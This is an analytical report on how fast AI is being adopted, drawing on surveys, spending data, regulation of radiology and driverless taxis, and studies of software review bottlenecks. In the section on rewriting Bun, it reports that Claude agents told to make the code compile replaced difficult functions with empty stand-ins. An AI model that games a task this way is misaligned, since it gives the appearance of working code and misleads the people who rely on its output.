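The Census rate of AI use by firms rose from 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026 (21.7% in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The AI Divide In Businesses* (2026)). If every firm will eventually use AI, the ceiling is 100%, the logistic growth rate k is about 0.38 per year, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 12 years. If half of all firms never will, the ceiling is 50%, k is about 0.50, and the climb from 10% to 90% of that ceiling (5% to 45% of all firms) takes about 9 years.

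The table repeats the calculation with later figures.

| Period | Rise in share of firms | Years, ceiling 100% | Years, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to July 2026 | 18% to 22% | 12 | 9 |
| November 2025 to early October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 9 | 6 |
| November 2025 to late October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.2% | 10 | 7 |

Adding a few more weeks of data reduces the estimate by three years, and adding the next survey raises it by one. Part of the first change comes from starting at 17.3%, the result of a single survey, instead of the rounded average of 18%. The estimate is too sensitive to use as a forecast, because it moves this much when the inputs change by less than a percentage point.

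The unknown ceiling matters more for longer-range forecasts. With the early October figures, both curves pass exactly through the same two points, but one gives 63% of firms using AI in January 2030 and the other gives 45%.

Payment data, which cover a different set of firms, suggest that adoption is rising faster. Ramp, which provides corporate cards, found that 56.8% of its American customers paid for AI in October 2026, as Inc. Russia (2026) reports. That is roughly in line with the curve Epoch AI had earlier fitted to Ramp's data, which reached 80% by 2028, though Epoch AI had reweighted the figures to resemble American business as a whole. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cautions that the data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. The data also don't measure how intensively firms use the AI they buy, so even a well-fitting adoption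 curve can't show this.

### How much of the work AI does

FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) uses the same survey of individuals as Allen. It shows that the share of American workers who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of all work hours in which people had help from AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same period.

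Dividing the share of work hours that AI assisted by the share of workers who used it gives a rough measure of how much of their work users did with AI. If users work average hours, that was about 15% of their working time in 2024 and 16% in 2026. So most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users, and only a little from people using AI for more of their work.

AI use is also thin within occupations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in over four fifths of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. Among the people who do a given task, at least a fifth use AI for it in just over 40% of tasks, and at least half do in less than 3% of tasks. Senior managers also use AI sparingly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the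 United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than two thirds of whom used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, is a better sign of deep adoption than opening a chatbot. In McKinsey's mid-2026 survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) reports that the figure stayed at 22% at smaller organisations. Respondents described themselves as "scaling", and using agents in one large department could be enough to justify the term. Only 37% of all respondents said AI had improved their organisation's operating profit.

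### Spending and revenue

Revenue has grown far faster than any of these measures. Anthropic's stated run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose fivefold, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. During those months, the Census rate rose from 18% to about 20%.

Anthropic took some of this from competitors. Its growth among Ramp's customers accelerated sharply in early 2026, while OpenAI's share levelled off. But much of the rest must have come from existing customers paying more, and Ramp's data show that there are few of them. Inc. Russia reports that about 1% of the firms in Ramp's sample account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from it. In October 2026, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median in the top 1% was $10,200.

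These firms are mainly technology companies, financial firms and start-ups with venture capital. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose, which fits Patel's view that AI use is modest except in programming. Customer support rose from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October. One would expect both from Frey's argument about checking, since mistakes are relatively easy to catch in either kind of work.

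Use has probably grown faster than spending, since the average price Ramp's customers paid for processing a given amount of text fell by 21% in a month. Even so, $47 billion is about 0.1% of the $50 trillion or so that workers worldwide earn each year. A small group of firms has adopted AI heavily and very quickly, but the typical firm spends little more on AI per employee than on coffee, and perhaps less.

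### Compared with the PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that by late 2024 generative AI had spread through the population faster than the personal computer or the internet had at the same age, and through workplaces about as fast as the PC. This comparison requires a start date for each technology, and they used the release of its first mass-market product, which for AI was ChatGPT.

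AI is now also spreading faster at work than the personal computer did. The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, cites Census figures showing that 24.6% of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and by the second quarter of 2026 the share was 45%. Computer use at work reached 49.8% in 1997 and, if it rose steadily from 1984, passed 45% around 1994 or 1995, some 13 years after the IBM PC's launch.

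Epoch AI made a similar comparison with household technologies. The trend across those technologies implied that a product launched in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach 10% of Americans and 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans as weekly users, and about six more months to reach 30%.

These comparisons make AI's spread look somewhat more impressive than it is. An office that wanted computers in 1984 had to buy them, and many of its staff had never used one, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Software that needs no new equipment has spread quickly before. The Economic Innovation Group notes that the share of American adults using social media rose from 5% to over 40% between 2005 and 2010.

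It is fair to call the speed at which people have tried AI at work unprecedented, but nobody has shown the same for the amount of work done with it. The typical AI user today has help for about a sixth of the week, whereas an accounts clerk who got a computer in 1984 may have worked at it all day.

### Differences between countries

British firms appear to be adopting AI quickly. In a government survey, 32% used at least one AI technology in 2026, up from 16% a year earlier, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026). Only 14% considered AI highly or critically important to their operations. The Office for National Statistics (2026), which covers firms with ten or more employees, found that use almost tripled between September 2023 and June 2026, or grew by just under 50% a year. The doubling in the government survey would therefore be either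 an acceleration or partly an effect of the sample. The British rate looks higher than the American one, but the US Census Bureau counts only use in the previous two weeks.

Across the rich countries of the OECD, 20.3% of firms and 52.1% of large firms used AI in 2025. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports the OECD's estimate that, without more government support, about 45% of firms and more than 80% of large firms would use it in 2030.

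Use in continental Europe is more uneven. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article, cites official figures for 2025 in which 8.4% of Bulgarians used AI at work, against an average of about 15% in the European Union. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found large differences between the United States and Europe and among European countries. Differences in the kinds of workers and firms each country has explain an important part of these gaps. Adoption is also correlated with how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. The same products are on sale in most of these countries, so access alone can't explain the gaps. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations determine how fast AI spreads.

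Data on AI use in poorer countries is much weaker. Market Business News' *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI* reports that 71% of 1,666 firms used AI, but all the firms surveyed had venture capital or private equity backing. Of those that used it internally, 57% were experimenting with it or using it in a limited way, and 10% had built it into their core processes.

### Productivity and employment

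If AI saves time at work, some of that time should eventually show up as higher national output. American workers estimate that generative AI saved them 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% in late 2024. The saving has grown by an average of about 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release three and a half years earlier, but by only about 0.4 points a year since late 2024. Output per hour would have risen by as much only if the workers' estimates were right and they had turned every saved hour into equally valuable work.

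In the March 2026 version of their paper, Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An October revision, which 24 Chasa summarises, covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. By then 78% of the firms used AI, and the executives thought it had raised annual productivity growth by just 0.2%.

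An effect this small is very hard to find in national statistics, because productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* (2025) cites an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, according to which the savings are starting to appear in those statistics. That may be true, but the executives' answers give little reason to credit AI with a large part of any recent improvement, unless firms are also building the hidden assets that the J-curve describes.

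The same executives expect more from AI over the next three years. In the March version, they predicted that it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

So far the totals show little sign of either change. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues found no clear evidence that employment had changed in industries that adopted more AI, and they discuss the limits of the data. In the Goldman Sachs survey of small firms, 6% of owners who used AI had reduced staff because of it and 5% had added positions.

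The averages may hide an effect among the firms that use AI most extensively. In the Census data, firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. Once *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* controls for those two factors, use by individual workers has no significant link to job cuts. This is a correlation, and a firm that already wanted to cut costs might both reorganise around AI and reduce its staff. The 2% figure comes from a time when most adopters had barely begun to reorganise, and it could change quickly if many more of them did.

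## How far laws and liability slow adoption

American health care is heavily regulated, yet in the Census data a larger share of its firms use AI than of firms in general. Doctors use it more still. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. They used it mostly to summarise medical research and write up notes, which needs nobody's permission. Rules matter much more when an AI system would make a diagnosis, drive a car or dismiss an employee on its own. (Permits for data centres and pauses in model development affect the supply of AI, not what a hospital or firm may do with it.)

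### Which rules better AI could satisfy

Better AI is more likely to satisfy rules that require approval before sale than to overcome other legal barriers. In the United States, companies need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that interprets medical scans. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a tool that assists a doctor only has to match tools already on sale. A tool that works without a doctor must also recognise scans it can't handle, such as blurred ones, and refuse to read them.

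Even an excellent model has to wait for approval, and Mousa writes that a retrained model must be approved again. If approval takes a year and developers produce a better model every six months, hospitals always use a model at least two generations behind the newest. Only the regulator can shorten that wait, for example by approving planned changes in advance.

Laws that reserve a task for a licensed person apply no matter how good the AI is. California's new AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* adds that the state's lawyers may not hand over core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. Lawyers can still use AI for a first draft, but firms will need a lawyer for such work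 until legislators change the law.

Liability depends partly on how accurate a system is, since fewer mistakes should lead to fewer claims. Doctors currently bear most of the risk. A lawyer quoted in AJMC (2026) says that software companies usually have little exposure, "leaving individual practitioners in hospitals holding the bag". Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. Mousa reports that one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

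Insurers fear that a single fault could harm many patients at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the clinics rely on different doctors, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and almost never more than $25 million. If they all rely on one program, with a 1% chance per year of a flaw that causes a claim at every clinic, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. A program ten times as reliable would cut the average cost to $1 million a year, but the possible loss would still be $1 billion.

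A manufacturer can take on this risk itself. Digital Diagnostics sells IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease, and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the program's errors if they have used it exactly as the FDA allows.

Better AI can't remove a legal duty of human review either, so Frey's "verification tax" would remain even if the AI stopped making mistakes. Human review also doesn't guarantee safety. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68% of them without the prompts. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that an image without a prompt showed no cancer.

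Limits on data use could slow advanced AI either less or more than they slow current AI. California will bar education companies from training AI on student records, but the ban would matter less to a system that could learn from fewer examples. By contrast, an AI worker that learned its job from a firm's files, as Patel imagines, would need access to far more private information than today's tools do.

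### Medical imaging

Regulation helped an early form of AI spread widely among radiologists. The FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying radiologists extra to use it in 2001, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of American mammograms. In one large study, clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

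In 2017, researchers released CheXNet, which detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists in tests. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR to work without a doctor, and it has since approved many assistive tools. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports an average of 264 authorisations a year for medical AI in 2023–2025, up from 1.8 a year in 1995–2014. By September 2026, the FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

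Many radiologists use AI, but only in limited ways. Mousa cites an estimate from 2024 that 48% of American radiologists used it at all. The Royal College of Radiologists reports in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* that 75% of British radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. The college found that AI had not yet reduced radiologists' workloads overall.

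American insurance claims show much lower use. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counted AI services that providers billed separately between 2018 and 2023. Only 8,272 of about 16 million patients, or roughly one in 1,900, had received one, although the number of services rose from 335 to 6,939 a year. These figures exclude AI built into scanners or used by hospitals without a separate charge.

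AI is only beginning to report scans on its own in routine work. In September 2026 the company Vara received a European certificate that lets its software report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

That was nine years after CheXNet, but regulation doesn't explain the whole delay. A careful hospital would have had reason to wait even if the law had let it use any tool. Mousa reports that a tool's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospital where its developers trained it. Evidence that the tools help patients is also scarce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found studies of results such as deaths or readmissions for only three of the devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025.

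Radiologists also do more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that reading scans took only 36% of their time. If AI did all of the reading and their other work stayed the same, each radiologist could handle about 56% more patients. The gain would be larger for the many who now work remotely and do little besides read scans.

### Driverless taxis

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2015 one of its cars carried a passenger through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, and in August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco.

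These dates suggest that development took much longer than getting permission. Arizona required few permits, so making the cars safe enough took most of the 11 years before the Phoenix service began. San Francisco followed less than three years later, and permits can account for only part of that gap, because the city's streets are also harder to drive on than Phoenix's suburbs.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is about 51,000 a day, or one for every 770 Californians, so most journeys in the state still have a human driver. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

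Waymo's driverless robotaxi service was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In the three newest, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, tens of thousands of people had signed up, and Waymo was giving them access gradually. Even where the law allows the cars, a shortage of vehicles or the company's caution can still limit their use.

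### Where few rules apply

Programmers need no licence, and most firms can use code written by AI without asking a regulator. Engineering dominates the AI spending in Ramp's data. Content moderation on social media is more automated. Mousa reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

A simple comparison of radiology with programming can't show how much of the difference in adoption is due to the law. Governments regulate most strictly where mistakes are hard to reverse, and buyers in those fields would be cautious even without the rules. A missed tumour may kill someone, whereas programmers can test code automatically and undo a change, and a moderator can restore a post.

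### New rules in Europe and California

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose providers must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The EU has postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it has postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028.

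The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Without the change, companies would have had to comply before they knew exactly how. The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient will not usually be high-risk on that ground.

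Another provision gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, which may discourage improvements. A system whose type is on sale before its deadline can stay on sale without new obligations unless its design changes significantly, in which case the full duties apply.

The high-risk duties did not yet apply in 2025, so they can't have directly caused the low European use of AI that year. But firms may have held back in anticipation of them, and data protection law already applied.

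A California law signed on 30 September 2026 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing employees on the basis of AI alone. If an employer relies mainly on a system's output, a person must confirm the decision using other evidence. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for frequent absence. The employer can't use the result if the employee's file shows that the absences were protected leave. This article says the law takes effect in January 2027, but National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, which lists a separate date for each new law, gives 1 July 2027.

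The law will probably slow adoption very little, because an employer can still use AI to monitor all its workers and needs a person only for the few it wants to punish. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* reports that he objected to its "overly broad restrictions".

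### Whether regulation is the binding limit

A limit is binding if removing it alone would increase use. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, appears to think regulation is binding in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him as saying, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," but disputes that the technology is ready.

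It is hard to argue that laws and liability are the main limit on adoption across the whole economy. Only about a quarter of American firms report using AI, though hardly any need permission to try a chatbot. Use can also be low for lightly regulated tasks inside a regulated profession. In the British survey, 58% of radiology departments used AI to pick out features on scans, which requires software approved as a medical device, but only 13% used it to plan staff rotas, which requires no such approval. In an older survey described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Which radiology AI tools are the Dutch using clinically?*, Dutch radiology departments named cost and IT problems as the main obstacles.

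Clear rules can also help AI spread. Hospitals know that someone has examined an approved product, and a precise label lets a manufacturer specify which errors it will pay for, as Digital Diagnostics does. But official approval and payment can also spread a tool that doesn't work well, as they did with the mammogram software, so trust in an approved tool can be misplaced.

Governments may relax rules that put their own firms at a disadvantage. The EU regulation mentions competitiveness among its aims, though it gives practical reasons for the delay. The American federal government has so far preferred a voluntary accord in which leading AI companies "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. But governments sometimes add rules despite competitive pressure. The same EU regulation bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without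 their consent, and Newsom signed 13 bills on the day he approved the dismissal law.

Those who think laws and liability slow adoption can argue that an average over all firms understates the effect in health, law, finance and transport, where rules matter most. These sectors are large, and the rest of the economy depends on them. The argument is convincing for decisions that AI would make alone, such as signing a radiology report. It is weaker for AI use in general, because doctors use AI widely and financial firms are among the heaviest spenders on it.

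Surveys of obstacles can't settle how much laws slow adoption, because obstacles overlap. Suppose that, of 100 hospitals, 70 say the law stops them from using an autonomous scan reader, 60 say the cost does, and 40 say both do. Changing the law alone would free only the 30 hospitals that named the law but not the cost. If the price had already fallen far enough that cost was no longer an obstacle, changing the law would free all 70.

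### Comparisons that would measure the effect

Researchers could learn more about how laws affect adoption by comparing places where the same product faces different rules. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* reviews 38 studies and compares the EU with the United States, but 24 of the studies each took place at a single institution, where every department works under the same law.

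Vara's certificate offers a better test. Researchers could record the share of normal breast screens that AI reports without a radiologist, both in the 32 countries the certificate covers and in similar countries that still require a radiologist. If the share rose from zero to 30% in the first group and to 5% in the second, the certificate would have added about 25 percentage points, provided the groups were otherwise alike. If it stayed near zero in both, something other than approval would be holding adoption back. Comparing the 32 countries with one another could also help show how insurers, payment rules and radiologist shortages affect adoption, since these vary between countries that all have the certificate.

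Software can help show how much regulation slows AI adoption, because programmers do similar work whether or not their product needs approval. Programmers at a company that makes heart monitors, which need approval, use many of the same tools as programmers at an online shop. If AI writes a similar share of the code at both companies, device regulation does little to slow adoption. A much smaller share at the heart monitor company would suggest that regulation slows adoption even in programming, where AI is most capable, though part of the gap could come from the extra care that any sensible firm takes with a heart monitor.

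## Skilled labour and the reorganisation of firms

A firm that is allowed to use AI still needs people to make it useful. Electricians and chip-plant technicians build and run the infrastructure, and a shortage of electricians limits how much computing power exists. Engineers and managers fit AI into the firm's systems and procedures, and experienced staff check its output. Without enough of these workers, firms get less from the computing power they already pay for.

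### Training people to build the infrastructure

American electricians usually train as apprentices for four or five years. Technicians who maintain the machines in a chip plant often take a two-year college course, though some start with a shorter certificate.

These delays matter most when demand rises suddenly. In a hypothetical region with 10,000 electricians, 800 leave the trade each year and 1,000 qualify, so the workforce grows by about 2% a year. If the region doubles its intake of apprentices today, growth stays at about 2% for four years and then rises to 11%.

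Data-centre builders can avoid the delay by paying more to hire electricians away from housebuilding, but then fewer homes get built. Apprentices can also do useful work before they qualify if a qualified worker supervises them. Forecasts of how many workers an industry will lack are therefore hard to interpret, because they depend on wages and building plans, which can change.

### Why faster tasks need not make a faster firm

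Suppose a company's programmers write 20 software changes a week, and its senior engineers have time to review 25. If AI doubles the programmers' output to 40, the company can still release only 25 changes a week, 25% more than before. The review queue then grows by 15 changes a week, and after ten weeks the reviewers are six weeks behind.

*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) cites a consultant who reports that at almost every company, some staff say AI makes them more productive, but the firm as a whole sees hardly any result. At a dinner for personnel executives, one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill without a clear explanation of what the money had bought. These are anecdotes, but studies of programmers show the same pattern in more detail.

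### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured progress by the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main version.

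The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

That figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool to isolate the effect of AI, and used coworkers' output in the same month to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Starting to use a tool raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more.

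The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI. The researchers' basic method gave an average effect of 42%, but two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted gave estimates of 14 to 18%. Neither lower estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these two methods understate a gain that grows with use.

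Developers may also game a public target, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They don't seem to have done that, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, but the count doesn't measure how valuable the code was. The company also had many new programs and didn't limit what developers could spend on AI tools, so the researchers treat their results as an upper envelope, not as typical.

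The company's total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewed 84% by the end, up from about 19%.

The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't rule out faults that take longer to appear, or code that nobody at the company understands any more.

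Reviewers elsewhere are under similar pressure. Most reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said AI had increased the number of pull requests, and most saw low-effort submissions from newcomers as a problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it.

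### From written code to released software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, through each stage of production. They used public activity and Microsoft's internal records to find out when each developer adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

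The table shows their estimates of output after adoption, relative to what it would have been without AI.

| Stage | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, is usually said to have risen by 180% and releases by 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the figure for commits includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for these agents, because they can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

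Demirer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a case of weak links. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. If writing and reviewing code had equal weight, unlimited free code would raise output by only 26% as long as the reviewers worked as before. If the firm reorganised so that the programmers who no longer had to write code became equally good reviewers, output would rise to 2.5 times its original level.

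The study also covered four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

The study covers only public projects, so it leaves out the software that companies write for themselves. It measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. A count of releases also misses improvements within each release, so a developer who published just as often but with twice as many features would appear to have gained nothing. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. The study uses matching on recent activity to try to correct for this, and the same method showed very small effects for two coding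 tools without AI.

### What METR has found since its slowdown result

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran the trial in which early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%. That result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took part again and were about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

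METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI, and others refused to take part. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

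Even an accurate measure of how much faster people work with AI could overstate what they gain. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of days, but the chart may never have been worth days of work. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. METR (2026) also estimated that seven of its own technical staff did the tasks they gave to a coding agent 1.5 to 13 times as fast, and called this a soft upper bound on their real gain.

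### Half a million lines in 11 days

One project went much faster than any of these averages. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. He was the only engineer supervising the work. He has an interest in the result, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

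At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, though he says he would never have assigned them to it. The realistic alternative was to keep the old version and continue fixing its faults.

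Checking was unusually easy here because the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks and worked for either language. Sumner also knew the program well enough to notice when the process was going wrong. Early on, copies of Claude interfered with one another's work. When he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change their instructions.

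The tests still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known errors that the translation introduced, all since fixed. He merged the new code on 14 May 2026, and Anthropic began shipping it in its programming tool, Claude Code, on 17 June. Willison (2026) found evidence of the new code in his own copy. But on 19 July, more than two months after the merge, the latest standard release of Bun still used the old code, though anyone could try the new version as a preview.

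Sumner's account is therefore consistent with the two larger studies. It shows how fast a project can go when good tests already exist and one expert can make every decision. Most companies have neither advantage, and a new product has no old version to compare it with.

### Reorganising the firm

In Eastwood's article, Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and put more resources into the later stages, such as releasing and maintaining software. They could retrain some programmers for this work or hire people. A company like the one He and colleagues studied would then need to plan how many reviewers it needs as carefully as how much code it writes, and decide in advance which changes can go out without human review.

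Few firms have gone far in reorganising their work around AI. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026), a Fortune commentary by Ming Lu of the investment firm KKR, cites McKinsey's 2026 survey, which found that only 21% of the organisations that use AI had redesigned their workflows from end to end. The 6% that counted as "high performers", which attributed more than 5% of their operating profit to AI, were three times as likely as the others to have redesigned their workflows.

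The figures support a weaker claim than Lu's conclusion that the organisation chart is the problem. If the percentages all refer to the same group of firms, about five in six of those that redesigned their workflows were still not high performers. Redesign may be necessary for large gains, but it isn't enough. Well-managed firms may also be better at both redesigning work and making money.

Lu also gives the precedent of enterprise resource planning systems, which link a firm's accounts, stock and orders in one program. These systems took 33 years to reach 57% of American firms. Like AI agents, they required departments to agree on common procedures.

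Firms that lack the skills to reorganise can hire consultants. Rob Hornby, who helps to run the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that companies trying to work out what to do with AI were bringing it a great deal of new business. He has an interest in saying that almost every company needs help, but we would expect a rush to hire consultants if these skills were scarce. Hornby also says that firms that fear being liable for an agent's mistakes are stopping projects. Hiring more consultants wouldn't remove that fear, because a bank, for instance, might still have to pay when an agent buys something the customer didn't want.

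### Whether AI can supply the missing skills

**Integration.** AI can already do some of the technical work of integrating AI into a firm. Old software is a common obstacle, and Sumner's project shows that AI can sometimes translate it in days. But that project started from a well-tested program, and results on ordinary old code are less encouraging. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in programs started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer programs also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

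The other part of integration is deciding who does what and who may approve it. AI can suggest a new procedure, but a manager has to impose it on departments that may lose staff or influence. Mollick's observations suggest that the present procedure may not be written down, either. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth.

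AI is taking over checking faster than the verification-tax argument implies. At the company with the doubling target, it reviewed most code within a year. It checks best against an independent standard, such as a test that the code either passes or fails. Without one, a second copy of the same model may miss the same mistakes as the first. Sumner's reviewing copies received only the code, not the writer's reasoning, which reduces this risk but can't remove it.

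Someone experienced also has to judge whether the checks are good enough. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of code written up to the end of 2024, in which less experienced programmers used AI most but only experienced ones became more productive. A study of newer tools by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers, so inexperience may now matter less for producing code. Neither result shows how well junior staff can judge code. If they learn judgement mainly by writing it, firms that hand all the writing to AI could be short of good reviewers in ten years.

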